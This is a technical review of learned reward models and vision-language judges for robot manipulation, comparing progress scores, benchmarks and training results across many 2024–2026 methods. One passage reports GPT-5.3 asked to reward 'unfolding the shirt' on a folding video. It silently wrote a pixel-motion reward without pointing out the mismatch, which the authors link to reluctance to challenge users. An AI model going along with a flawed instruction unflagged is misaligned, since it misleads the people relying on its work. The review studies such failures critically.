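The simulated experiments covered six tabletop tasks from Meta-World, with 100 expert rollouts per task and no reward from the simulator. PROGRESSOR outperformed five earlier methods, including GAIL, on most tasks. In the drawer-opening and hammering tasks, it overtook the other methods within a tenth of the training. Nearly all the other methods failed to open a door or insert a peg.

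Without push-back, PROGRESSOR did clearly worse on the door and hammer tasks but still beat every other method on drawer opening and reaching. Push-back eventually did harm on reaching, where the agent succeeded after about a tenth of training and then its true reward declined. Ayalew and colleagues suspect that push-back penalised behaviour that was already close to the expert's, which fits the calculation above. They chose the factor of 0.9 after a comparison on one task with a single random seed, so other tasks may need a different value.

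For the real robot, a UR5 arm, they trained the network on about 1.29 million frames of people cooking, filmed from the cook's viewpoint. They recorded 40 demonstrations for each of four tasks: opening a drawer, closing it, pushing a block and putting a cup in a box. Half the demonstrations failed, for instance because the gripper missed the handle by a few centimetres. The robot learned by imitation, with each recorded moment weighted by $\exp(0.1\,r)$. Over 20 trials per task, it succeeded more often on average than with plain imitation or with weights from two other video-trained networks.

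This is good evidence that a network trained on human videos can distinguish useful robot footage from useless footage. The experiment did not test the whole method, because it left out push-back and the arm never learned by trial and error. It is also puzzling that a reward of 1 gives a moment only 10.5% more weight than a reward of 0. Unless the uncertainty term widened that range considerably, the weighting barely distinguished success from failure.

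PROGRESSOR also assumes that a task never returns to an earlier state. A running animal returns to the same pose with every stride, so in clips like those in the bi-level experiments, the same image would need many different labels.

### Scoring shuffled frames with a frozen VLM

*Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) introduces Generative Value Learning (GVL), which produces progress scores without training a network. GVL gives Gemini 1.5 Pro a task description and 30 frames from a video, and asks what percentage of the task is complete in each frame. The model answers in sequence, so each answer can take the earlier ones into account. On a set of robot videos, asking about one frame at a time instead reduced the agreement between scores and time from 0.74 to −0.08.

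When the frames were in their original order, the VLM tended to produce steadily rising percentages for every video, including failed attempts. Ma and colleagues suggest that training on ordered video makes the order a cue. GVL therefore shuffles the frames, so the VLM has to use what each image shows. GVL also identifies the true first frame for the VLM, because videos of a drawer opening and a drawer closing can contain the same images.

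The prompt can also include demonstrations as shuffled frames with their correct percentages. On 250 difficult two-armed tasks, one demonstration raised the median agreement with time from 0.12 to 0.37. A video of a person doing the task also helped, even though the VLM was scoring a robot.

The measure of agreement in these results is value-order correlation (VOC), the correlation between the frames' ranking by score and their ranking by time. It ranges from −1 when the rankings are exactly reversed to 1 when they are identical. If five frames score 0, 20, 10, 60 and 100, only the second and third are out of order, and the VOC is 0.9. Scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 have a VOC of 1, even though the final score of 5 suggests that the task has barely begun.

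VOC is a sensible test on an expert's video, where progress should rise with time. Ma and colleagues also use it to judge the videos, reasoning that a VLM will struggle to order the frames of a clumsy or repetitive attempt. They counted simulated attempts with a VOC below 0.5 as failures, and this was right 71% of the time, or 75% with a demonstration in the prompt. Asking the VLM directly whether the attempt succeeded gave the right answer 62% of the time. But a poor camera angle can also lower VOC, and a robot that smoothly carries the wrong object to the target may get a high VOC because the frames are easy to order.

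On seven real tasks with a two-armed robot, imitation training used GVL's scores to weight each recorded action. Success improved on four tasks, stayed the same on one and fell on the two with the lowest VOC (0.09 and 0.19), where the overhead camera did not show enough detail. In Ayalew and colleagues' experiments, GVL did about as well as PROGRESSOR on closing the drawer and moving the cup, but much worse on opening the drawer and pushing the block.

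### Playing videos backwards to make failures

Successful clips give a network no examples of lost progress. *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) creates some by stopping a clip at a random frame and then playing part of it in reverse. If the 11-frame drawer clip stops at frame 6 and runs back three frames, its labels rise from 0 to 0.6 in steps of 0.1, then fall to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. The same change makes a hand that grasps a cup appear to let go of it afterward. The network also learns to output zero progress when the video and the instruction don't match.

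A network could still do well on forward clips by counting frames. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues marked only the first frame's position. They tested the trained network on 17 simulated tasks that were not in the training data, first with expert demonstrations and then with attempts by partly trained agents. For the attempts, they checked whether the average reward rose from failures to near-successes to successes.

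| Reward model | Agreement with time on demonstrations | Agreement with the correct ranking of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| ReWiND | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| ReWiND without reversed clips | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| ReWiND with every frame's position marked | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| GVL | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| Video-Language Critic | 0.62 | −0.18 |

Marking every position improved the scores on demonstrations but worsened the ranking of attempts. Video-Language Critic was trained here on only a few successful demonstrations per task. Its scores followed the order of frames fairly well, but it tended to rank the attempts in the wrong order. A reward model chosen for its fit to demonstrations could therefore be the worse one for training. The exact values are uncertain because there were only six attempts per task, but the gaps are large.

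The differences also appeared in training. On eight new simulated tasks, agents reached a typical success rate of 79% with ReWiND and about 40% with Video-Language Critic. On a pair of real robot arms, an hour of reinforcement learning with ReWiND's reward raised the average success rate over five tasks from 12% to 68%, while Video-Language Critic's reward raised it only from 8% to 10%.

In the real-robot experiments, a person watched and signalled when the robot had succeeded, which gave it a bonus and ended the attempt. Without a large enough bonus, the robot would collect more reward by stopping just short of the goal, because it receives 0.9 at every step while it waits at an estimated progress of 0.9, but receives nothing more once it finishes the task. Zhang and colleagues could not replace the person with a threshold on the progress score, because the range of scores varied between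 new tasks.

Reversed clips also cover only some kinds of failure. A dropped cup may roll away or break, and it doesn't retrace the path of the lift. A reversed clip of a successful grasp doesn't show a gripper missing the cup and continuing to the shelf empty. SOLE-R1, a later reward model, also trains on reversed clips.

### Large Reward Models

Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, first released in March 2026, apply time labels to a general-purpose VLM, Qwen3-VL, with 8 billion parameters. The videos come from 24 sources: 20 sets of real robot recordings, two collections of people handling objects and two simulators. From each video they take 11 frames, evenly spaced in time, and label them 0.0, 0.1 and so on up to 1.0. They then train three separate models:

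- The contrastive model compares the current image with an earlier one and gives +1 if the current one is closer to the goal, or −1 if the earlier one is.
- The progress model gives a score from 0.0 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1.
- The completion model gives 1 if the task is done and 0 if not.

Training reduced the progress model's average error on held-out videos from 0.378 to 0.302, which is still a poor fit to the labels. A model that always answered 0.5 would have an average error of only 0.273 if all 11 labels are equally common in the test data, as the sampling suggests. Such a model would be useless as a reward, so average error is a bad guide to a reward's value. Despite this poor fit, the progress scores separated better states from worse ones fairly well on simulated rollouts, as measured by the simulator.

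Wu and colleagues used the models to improve an imitation-trained robot policy on simulated tasks from ManiSkill3. To save computing time, they requested a new score every ten steps and reused it in between.

| Reward for further training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (the starting policy) | 55.6% |
| Contrastive | 56.6% |
| Completion | 57.0% |
| Progress | 58.9% |
| All three added together | 55.3% |
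| The simulator's own reward | 60.7% |

The progress model produced about two-thirds as much improvement as the simulator's reward, but the improvement is small. The starting policy's success rate varied by 3.3 points (one standard deviation) between evaluation runs, and Wu and colleagues trained only one policy per reward. The untrained Qwen3-VL scored 57.6% as a completion judge, slightly above the trained version.

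The gains on real robots are much larger. The starting policy made 60 attempts at each of four tasks, and the progress model scored images from each attempt. For imitation training, the best attempts were repeated in the data, others were cut off shortly after their highest score, and the worst were discarded. The table gives successes out of 60.

| Task | Starting policy | Selected by untrained Qwen3-VL | Selected by the progress model |
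|---|---|---|---|
| Put a toy giraffe in a bowl | 23 | 27 | 34 |
| Stack a can on a cube | 26 | 19 | 33 |
| Open a drawer | 28 | 11 | 37 |
| Pull a tissue from a box | 5 | 57 | 53 |

Training on time labels made the selection more reliable across tasks, which is the best argument for it here. But choosing among finished attempts is easier than rewarding an agent that is still learning, because the robot cannot adapt its behaviour to errors in the scores. PROGRESSOR and GVL also used their scores on real robots only to weight recordings. Of the four methods, only ReWiND used its progress score for trial-and-error learning on a real robot, and a person confirmed success.

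### Pauses, mistakes and recoveries

Real attempts often don't move steadily towards the goal. A robot may stop, drop the object, pick it up and try again while time keeps running. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, October 2026) presents a benchmark that marks such moments frame by frame. It contains 3,156 episodes, or about 15.7 hours, of a robot handling parcels and scanning medicine bottles. Every episode ends in success, but 263 include mistakes such as empty grasps and drops.

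The mistakes occur mostly when a policy controls the robot. On the bottle task, they appear in 66 of the 959 expert demonstrations (7%), compared with 179 of the 244 episodes (73%) in which a policy controlled the robot and a person stepped in to correct it. A progress model trained on the demonstrations would therefore have few examples of the mistakes it later has to score.

Wang and colleagues use labels that fall during a mistake. Suppose progress has been rising by 0.01 per frame and stands at 0.4 when the robot drops a bottle. If the mistake lasts 20 frames, the label falls by 0.01 per frame to 0.2, then rises again towards the value it usually has at the end of that stage of the task. The real loss of progress may be sudden, so the label is still approximate, but it moves in the right direction.

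VOC can penalize a model for predicting such labels correctly. If true progress over six frames is 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, a model that scores every frame correctly has a VOC of only 0.71, while a model whose score simply rises with each frame has a VOC of 1. Wang and colleagues therefore compare the ranking of scores with the ranking of their corrected labels instead of with the order of the frames.

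Their own model, REMORA, keeps a memory of earlier images and predicts a full distribution over progress. When an image fits two stages of a task, the distribution can have two peaks, say at 0.2 and 0.8. PROGRESSOR's single normal distribution would tend to put its mean between them, at a value that fits neither stage. REMORA picks the peak nearest to its previous estimate. On the bottle task, using this peak instead of the middle of the distribution cut the average error from 0.060 to 0.033.

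SARM, an earlier model trained on the same labels, had an average error of 0.035 on the bottles and ordered the frames slightly better than REMORA, with a rank correlation of 0.978 against 0.959. REMORA had a clearer lead on parcels, with an average error of 0.011 against SARM's 0.018, but only one of the 196 parcel test episodes contained a mistake. Frames marked as mistakes make up about 1.3% of the benchmark, so these averages mostly reflect frames without marked mistakes. Wang and colleagues did not report the error on the marked frames alone, and they did not train a robot on the scores.

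*RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests for the clock shortcut by playing a successful clip forwards and then backwards as one video. A score that rises with time gets full marks for the first half and the worst possible marks for the second. *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduced a similar test earlier, with whole clips reversed. On RoboValue, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 90 for tracking progress, which includes the forwards-and-backwards test, but only 13 for handling failures and recoveries. Recognising a reversed video is evidently much easier than recognising that a robot's second attempt to pick something up has also failed.

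Liang and colleagues tested both models on 1,117 videos of real robots. GVL, now running on Gemini 3.8 Flash, detected 42% of the moments when progress was lost, and only about one in six of the drops it reported was real. The progress version of Large Reward Models left its score unchanged on about three-quarters of the moments when progress rose or fell. An agent trained on moment-to-moment changes in GVL's score would often lose reward for useful actions, while one trained on changes in the other model's score would usually get no signal.

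Several models from 2026 therefore learn from real mistakes as well as from the timing of frames. *Event2Reward* (2026) uses time labels from expert clips to set the scale of the progress score, then adds comparisons from recorded stalls, setbacks and recoveries. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) trains on annotated retries and checks whether the score falls and rebounds around them. *ProgressFlip* (2026) learns from episodes in which a person takes over from a failing robot. It has to handle the takeover carefully, because comparing frames from before and after it would credit the robot with the person's repair.

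## How accurately models judge robot videos

Researchers need recordings of failures to test whether a judge recognises them, but public robot datasets contain few. In 2026, one team addressed this shortage by turning successful videos into failures, and another by using attempts that people had watched and scored.

### Failures made from successful videos

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, January 2026) introduced a benchmark for judges and two new judges. Most of the videos come from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million robot demonstrations from many laboratories. Those videos all show a robot succeeding, so the team created examples of failure by changing either the instruction or the video.

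The team made some examples of failure by keeping a video and changing its instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot on the stove is only a partial success if the instruction was to put the pepper on a shelf, and a complete failure if it was to clean the pot. GPT-5 mini described each video and planned instructions for different degrees of failure, a smaller language model wrote them, and GPT-5 mini checked the results. For other examples, the team kept the instruction and cut the video off early, so that the robot stops with the job partly done.

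The judge watches the whole video and gives one score for the final state:

| Score | Final state |
|---|---|
| 1 | No change relevant to the task |
| 2 | A small but insufficient change |
| 3 | Good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements unmet |
| 4 | One minor requirement unmet |
| 5 | Every requirement met |

In all of these manufactured failures, the robot competently completes either a different task or only part of the right one. None shows a fumble, such as the gripper closing beside the handle. The benchmark's natural failures come from RoboArena, a project in which people at several sites run robot policies on tasks of their choice and score each attempt from 0 to 100. Lee and colleagues converted those scores to the five-point scale.

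The final test set has 2,831 videos, including 1,000 from RoboArena. One person checked each label and discarded any that looked wrong. The checking screen also displayed GPT-5 mini's reasoning, which may have made the model's mistakes harder to notice.

### The January 2026 ranking

The measure of accuracy is mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance between the judge's score $\hat r_i$ and the correct score $r_i$ over $N$ videos:

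$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|\hat r_i - r_i|$$

Suppose the correct scores for four videos are 5, 4, 2 and 1. A judge that gives scores of 5, 3, 2 and 4 has errors of 0, 1, 0 and 3, so its mean absolute error (MAE) is 1. A judge that gives 4, 5, 1 and 2 is off by one every time and also has an MAE of 1. The first judge would probably do more harm in training, because it scores a complete failure above an attempt that nearly succeeded.

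The team tested 22 models, including their own RoboReward 4B and 8B, versions of Qwen3-VL trained on 45,072 scored videos. No task description appears in both the training and test sets. The table shows some of the results.

| Rank | Model | MAE, all datasets | MAE, RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| 2 | GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| 3 | GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
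| 4 | RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| 5 | Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| 7 | Qwen3-VL 8B, without the extra training | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| 11 | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| 22 | Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 1.607 | 1.443 |

If the five scores were equally common, a model that always answered 3 would have an MAE of 1.2. Four of the 22 models did worse. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 ranked eleventh, although Google had trained it specifically for robotics tasks, including estimating progress.

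GPT-5 mini may have placed second partly because the team used it to check the benchmark's manufactured labels and kept only those it accepted. Its score therefore partly measures agreement with its own earlier judgments. On RoboArena, where people gave the scores, the untrained Qwen3-VL 8B was slightly more accurate than GPT-5 mini. But GPT-5 mini beat the larger GPT-5 there too, so the label checking can't fully explain its ranking.

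The overall figure averages 23 datasets with equal weight. RoboArena supplies more than a third of the videos and all the natural failures, but makes up only about 4% of that average. A team choosing a judge for reinforcement learning should probably pay more attention to the RoboArena column.

Accuracy also varied greatly between datasets. RoboReward 8B, the top-ranked model, had an error of 0.10 on one set of pick-and-place videos and 1.39 on videos of two arms handling a towel. On household tasks such as making coffee, its error was 1.20, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 0.17. Even the model with the best overall ranking could be a poor choice for a particular robot and camera.

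The team also trained the 4B model without any manufactured failures. Its overall error rose from 0.845 to 1.450, worse than the 1.032 it had before training, probably because every remaining Open X-Embodiment video had a score of 5. On RoboArena, however, the error hardly changed (0.797 without manufactured failures, 0.806 with them). The team concludes that manufactured failures are needed to cover many robots and scenes. But the same procedure made the failures in the training data and in the other 22 test datasets, so the model may also have partly learned to recognise failures made that way. These results are not enough to separate the two explanations, because the only natural failures come from one type of robot.

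The models in this ranking date from 2025, and newer ones have overtaken them. By November 2026, *D&A* (Memmel, Yin and colleagues, 2026) had beaten RoboReward on this benchmark using GPT-6 Astra.

### Does a more accurate judge train a better robot?

Measuring a reward model's accuracy on recorded videos is useful if it predicts results in training. Lee and colleagues tested this on three simulated tasks. They saved a reward model at several stages of its training, measured each version's error on held-out videos, and trained a robot policy on each version's rewards. More accurate versions produced more successful policies, with a correlation of 0.83.

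That relationship is strong, but it comes mostly from comparing versions of one model on familiar tasks. Two judges with the same average error could make different mistakes, and a policy might be able to exploit only one of the judges.

The same simulations informed the choice of a five-point scale. Policies trained on learned progress scores did nearly as well as those trained on the simulator's true success signal, whether the scores were continuous or had five levels. Policies trained with a learned judge that answered only "success" or "failure" did much worse. People also find it easier to label videos consistently with five levels than on a continuous scale.

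In the real-robot trials, a WidowX arm practised putting a toy monkey on a yellow towel and opening a drawer, both new tasks for the judges. Each training run lasted 6,000 steps, or at least 85 attempts, with one reward at the end of each attempt. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

| Source of reward | Monkey on towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
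| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

With 20 trials, RoboReward's advantage over Gemini on the monkey task is convincing (10 successes against 2), but the gap between RoboReward and the person could be partly chance. The two models rank in the same order as on the benchmark, but with only two models this would happen half the time by chance.

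Gemini's individual errors help explain its poor results. In one attempt, the gripper missed the handle and the drawer stayed shut, but Gemini gave it 5 out of 5. When asked to describe the video, it wrote that the fingers had closed around the handle and pulled. In another, the drawer opened, but Gemini gave it 2, and its description ended with the gripper about to grasp. Gemini also gave 5 to an attempt that ended with the monkey still hanging above the towel, and a policy trained on such scores would get no more reward for letting go.

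### Comparing judges with people on RoboArena

The five-point scale measures only the final state, so it can miss damage along the way. *Position*, a 2026 ICML paper by Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, compared three reward models with people's overall assessments of RoboArena attempts. These assessments could reflect unsafe contact, a poor grasp or a shortcut.

The reward models were ReWiND, trained on Open X-Embodiment; GVL, running on GPT-5; and Robo-Dopamine, a VLM fine-tuned to estimate progress from three camera views and an image of the goal. The test covered 723 tasks, with two to six attempts at each. For attempt $i$, the researchers added up the model's rewards over time to get a total $\hat y^i$ and compared it with the person's score $y^i$. Accuracy is the share of pairs that the model puts in the same order as the person:

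$$A = \frac{\sum_c \sum_{(i,j)\in P_c} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{sign}(\hat y^i-\hat y^j)=\text{sign}(y^i-y^j)\big]}{\sum_c |P_c|}$$

Here $P_c$ is the set of pairs for task $c$ in which the person scored one attempt higher. If a person gives three attempts 100, 60 and 0 and the model's totals are 8, 9 and 2, the model orders two of the three pairs correctly, for an accuracy of 0.67. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average.

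The three models' accuracy was between 0.72 and 0.77 on picking up and placing objects. It fell to the low to mid 0.6s on turning objects to a new orientation and on pouring. Accuracy on tool use, such as wiping a whiteboard, was between 0.52 and 0.62, so the worst model was barely better than guessing. The tool-use figures are less certain because they come from 47 tasks, compared with 427 for picking and placing.

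Some of the errors may come from adding up the rewards, if attempts differ in length. A robot that finishes in 50 frames with an average reward of 0.5 gets a total of 25, while one that struggles for 100 frames with an average of 0.3 gets 30. This would make the models look worse at ranking attempts than their scores for individual frames would suggest.

In two videos, models' rewards did not fall when the robot made a mistake, and adding up the rewards differently would not fix this. In the first, which Tian and colleagues recorded on their own robot, the instruction was to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models' rewards kept rising as the lid approached the table. In the second, from RoboArena, a robot poured nuts from a cup and some landed outside the plate, but the rewards from ReWiND and GVL kept rising through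 the spill.

In both videos, the robot moves closer to finishing the task, so a model that measures only progress could reasonably raise its score. Clean demonstrations never show a lid hitting a bowl, so they provide little basis for scoring the collision lower.

### Showing the judge examples of failure

Tian and colleagues then tested whether examples of failure would help, using GVL because its prompt can include examples. The first version of the prompt described common failures on the task in words, based on comments from RoboArena's evaluators. This made little or no difference.

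Adding images from real failures raised accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking and pushing. Failures on these tasks tend to be obvious, such as grasping the wrong object. The images were not enough for tool-use tasks.

The third version also gave a reward for each moment of the failed attempt. RoboArena has only one score per attempt, so the researchers used GVL to generate these rewards. They had it score a pair of attempts ten times, kept the scores that ranked the pair as the person had, and put the worse attempt into the prompt with its scores. This raised accuracy by about 10% even on pouring and tool use. In one video, a robot dropped a wiper partway through, and GVL's reward fell sharply at that moment only when the prompt included these scored examples.

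This method guarantees only that the better attempt has the higher total, so the example rewards may still fall at the wrong moment. The examples came from the same tasks as the attempts GVL scored. The experiment therefore supports collecting failures for the task being scored, but provides less evidence about whether failures on other tasks would help.

### Why recordings of failure are scarce

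Failures are harder to collect from robots than from language models, which can produce thousands of bad answers quickly. A robot has to perform each failure physically, which takes time and can damage equipment, and someone then has to reset the scene. Teams that train by imitation usually filter out the failures that do occur. Tian and colleagues ask laboratories and companies to release recordings of these failures. They also suggest simulating failures, but as a supplement, because simulators handle complex contact and rare events poorly.

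One objection Tian and colleagues consider is that VLMs may not need more examples of accidents, because they have already seen many on the internet. They reply that such footage doesn't show how people would judge a particular robot's behaviour. Their own results give this some support, since describing the failures in words barely helped GPT-5.

Another proposal is to have judges output an uncertainty estimate with each reward, so that training can ignore doubtful rewards. But the rate of false positives is hard to estimate without examples of failure. A third proposal is to replace learned judges with explicit rules, such as formulas in temporal logic. Rules can also need examples of failure. Without them, Video2STL set its tolerance for an upright peg too wide.

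### Robometer and comparisons between attempts

Prompting shows that failed attempts can help an existing judge. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, March 2026) tests whether they also help when training one. Labels based on time don't suit a failed attempt, since the robot may have achieved nothing by the halfway point. For these attempts, the Robometer model learns from the comparison with a successful attempt, which is clearly better.

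Each training example contains an instruction and two videos of eight frames each. A VLM with 4 billion parameters predicts which video fulfils the instruction better, and also predicts progress and success for each frame of the first video. Training minimises the sum of three errors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{prog}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{succ}}$$

The preference error $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$ is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the video labelled as better. The error is 0.11 when $p$ is 0.9 and 1.61 when $p$ is 0.2. All three predictions come from the same network, so learning to compare attempts can also improve the progress scores.

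The comparisons need no new human labels. Each one pairs a success with a failure on the same task, the correct task with a different one, or a clip with a partly reversed version of itself. The training data contains over a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot, along with videos of people.

The developers tested Robometer on new recordings from three universities, with failed, mediocre and successful attempts at each task. They measured how well it ranked the attempts using Kendall's $\tau$, the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. If there are no ties, a $\tau$ of 0.64 means 82% of pairs are in the right order.

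| Training | Agreement with frame order in successful videos | Kendall's $\tau$ | Average final score of successes minus that of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons, but no failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

Comparisons helped considerably even without recorded failures, and adding the failures helped further. Agreement with frame order barely changed, so a team that measured only this agreement would have missed the improvement.

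The model also needs both videos as input at once to get the full benefit. When it scored each video separately and learned through the Bradley-Terry formula, as in RL-VLM-F, Kendall's $\tau$ was only 0.33.

In another test, training without the reversed clips lowered $\tau$ from 0.64 to 0.48, while training without comparisons between better and worse attempts lowered it only to 0.59. Manufactured failures contributed more than recorded ones in this experiment, which complicates the case for real failures. However, the recorded failures were not all real. Nearly three-quarters of the trajectories in the datasets that mix successes and failures come from simulators, so the test is weak evidence of what a large collection of real failures would add.

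Robometer's rewards also worked better than RoboReward 4B's for training robots. When a robot arm learned to move a bowl from a dish rack to the table, its success rate rose from 20% to 85% in 45 minutes or less with Robometer, and to 55% with RoboReward. On a two-stage task, putting corn in a pot and then adding the lid, success rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and stayed at 20% with RoboReward. RoboReward often gave its top score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. The comparison was somewhat unfair to RoboReward, because the experimenters used it to score attempts in progress, but its developers had trained it to give one score at the end.

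The ranking of these judges also depends on the test. On RoboReward's benchmark, a version of Robometer trained only on RoboReward's data had an error of 0.75, lower than RoboReward 4B's but higher than RoboReward 8B's. On Robometer's own test, the same version had a $\tau$ of 0.55, higher than both the 4B model (0.50) and the 8B model (0.47).

### Recorded attempts and trained agents

How accurate a judge needs to be depends on its use. In their November 2026 survey, Liang and colleagues tested 27 judges on videos of real robots. The best final scores ranked whole attempts well enough to choose recordings for imitation training. Scores for individual moments were less reliable because they tended to follow the course of the attempt more closely than the state of the task. RoboReward was good at filtering finished attempts but the worst at detecting lost progress. No judge indicated when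 the camera had missed the view needed to tell whether the task had succeeded.

All these accuracy figures come from recorded attempts by robots that had not been trained to score well with the judge being tested. If a judge gives full marks to a kind of failure that makes up 1% of the recordings, its average accuracy drops only slightly, but an agent trained on that judge could learn to fail that way every time.

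The robot trials come closer to testing this, since the robots trained on the judges' rewards. But the training method left the original policy unchanged and adjusted only the random noise from which it generates movements. Unlike an agent that learns from scratch, the robots could therefore choose only among movements the policy could already produce, which probably limited their ability to find new ways to fool the judge.

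## Judges that assume the task succeeded

In the RoboReward trials, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave full marks to a gripper that had missed a drawer's handle, and described the gripper's fingers closing around it. Memmel and colleagues attribute such errors to confirmation bias, the human tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes. In a model judge, the instruction takes the place of the belief, so the judge reports that the robot did what it was supposed to do. Memmel and colleagues' method, Describe and Assess (D&A), hides the instruction from the model that describes the video.

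### A reward for unfolding a shirt

In April 2026, the team gave GPT-5.3 a video of a robot folding a shirt and asked it to reward each moment of "unfolding the shirt". Without pointing out that the video showed the opposite task, GPT-5.3 wrote a short program that measures how much the pixels change from one frame to the next and rescales the results to between 0 and 1.

This program gives a reward of 1 to the frame with the most movement and 0 to a frame in which nothing moves. A robot could score well by waving its arm over the shirt, while one that folded the shirt and stopped would get 0 once it stopped moving. The program can't distinguish folding from unfolding, because a video played backwards has the same pixel changes in reverse order.

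Memmel and colleagues attribute this to fine-tuning on human feedback, which makes models reluctant to challenge what a user says. The example doesn't establish that cause, since the same program would have ignored a correct instruction too. Better evidence comes from their test that paired videos with instructions for other tasks. D&A consistently gave these pairs zero progress, and judges trained on robot data also told right pairs from wrong ones, but earlier methods that rely on prompting alone did not. In their survey of robot reward models, Liang and colleagues similarly found that most judges that compared two frames reported progress even when the camera view showed nothing of the task.

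### Describing first and scoring afterwards

D&A divides the work between separate model calls that share no context:

1. The lister sees the video and the instruction, and names the objects in the scene, including irrelevant ones.
2. The describer sees the frames and the list, but not the instruction. It describes each frame, and its prompt warns that the robot is imperfect and forbids guessing what it is trying to do.
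3. The assessor sees the instruction and the descriptions, but no video. It first writes a success criterion, a statement of what the scene would look like if the task were complete.
4. In the same call, the assessor scores each moment from 0 to 100% against that criterion. Scores may fall as well as rise.

With $o_{1:T}$ for the frames and $l$ for the instruction, the rewards are

$$r_{1:T} = A\big(l,\ D(o_{1:T},\ E(o_{1:T}, l))\big)$$

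where $E$ is the lister, $D$ the describer and $A$ the assessor. The instruction reaches the describer only through the list of objects. To save time, the system typically describes just eight frames and fills in the rewards between them by interpolation, so it can miss a brief drop and recovery.

In one printed example, a two-armed robot has to turn on a light bulb. According to the descriptions, one gripper touches the switch, the other touches the bulb, and the bulb stays unlit. The criterion requires a lit bulb. The score rises to 30% while the gripper is on the switch, then returns to 0 by the end. A judge that assumed success could easily have thought the gripper flipped the switch. The describer still guessed a little when it wrote that the gripper was "attempting to manipulate" the switch.

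The describer must not receive the instruction because it would then tend to describe the intended task instead of what happened, and the assessor can't check the description against the video. But a describer with no information about the task may leave out details the assessor needs. If the instruction names a book by its title and the description mentions only "the book with an orange spine", the assessor can't tell whether the robot took the right one. The list solves this by giving the describer the right names for objects without revealing which ones the task involves.

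Memmel and colleagues tested each part with Gemini 3.7 Flash on RBM-EVAL-OOD, the benchmark of unfamiliar robot videos that came with Robometer. The table gives Kendall's $\tau$ for the ranking of attempts.

| Method | Without a success criterion | With a success criterion |
|---|---|---|
| One call that sees video and instruction | 0.486 | 0.561 |
| Separate describer, no object list | 0.343 | 0.457 |
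| Separate describer with object list | 0.546 | 0.626 |

Separating description from assessment made the ranking worse unless the describer had the list, in which case it added about 0.06. The written criterion helped in every version. The experiment did not include a separate describer that knew the instruction, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from hiding the instruction. *Execution Logs Sway VLM Judges of Robot Progress* (Zhao and Yang, 2026) provides some outside support. It reports that text beside the frames can overturn a judge's correct verdict, and that asking the judge to describe the scene first does not reliably prevent this while the text remains in view.

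### TOPReward and the probability of "True"

Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, had a different explanation for poor scores from untrained judges. They suspected that open VLMs understand robot videos well enough but are bad at writing numbers. Their method, released in February 2026, therefore never asks for one. The prompt shows the video up to time $t$, states that it shows a robot completing the task, and asks whether the statement is true. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to "True" as its next word:

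$$r_t = \log p(\text{True} \mid o_{1:t},\, l)$$

A probability of 0.9 gives a reward of about −0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives −4.6. To draw a progress curve, Chen and colleagues rescale the rewards within each video:

$$s_t = \frac{r_t - \min_j r_j}{\max_j r_j - \min_j r_j}$$

Suppose the probability of "True" rises from 0.001 to 0.9 in a successful video and from 0.001 to 0.01 in a failed one. The raw rewards end far apart, but both rescaled curves end at 1. Chen and colleagues use the rescaled rewards only to plot and evaluate progress within a video. If they were used for training, they would reward this failure as much as the success.

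The prompt for the raw reward asserts success before asking about it, which invites the model to agree. The main progress tests could not reveal this bias because they used only successful videos. On 497 successful videos, TOPReward with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.94 for agreement with time, against 0.32 for GVL with the same model.

TOPReward's reward does depend on the instruction. On 150 successful videos, the average raw reward was −1.68 with the correct instruction and −5.04 with one from another task, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 19% and 0.6%. Chen and colleagues also separated successes from failures well, but they used a different score, which combined the rise in "True" relative to "False" over the video with a yes-or-no question about the whole attempt. Given a random success and a random failure, this score ranked the success higher about 94%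 of the time. The two collections that supplied the videos shared only six tasks, so differences between tasks may have made the separation easier. *RoboJev* (2026) also weighs "true" against "false", but uses the result only to judge whether the finished attempt succeeded.

Judges can reject an attempt at the wrong task more easily than a near miss at the right one. Liang and colleagues tested failures in which the robot made the right motion without the required effect, or didn't meet a condition of the task, such as the destination. TOPReward gave at least half of these failures a final score at least as high as the median for completed attempts at the same task. Choosing the attempt with the highest score found the most complete one less often than choosing at random.

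### The banana and the ice cream cone

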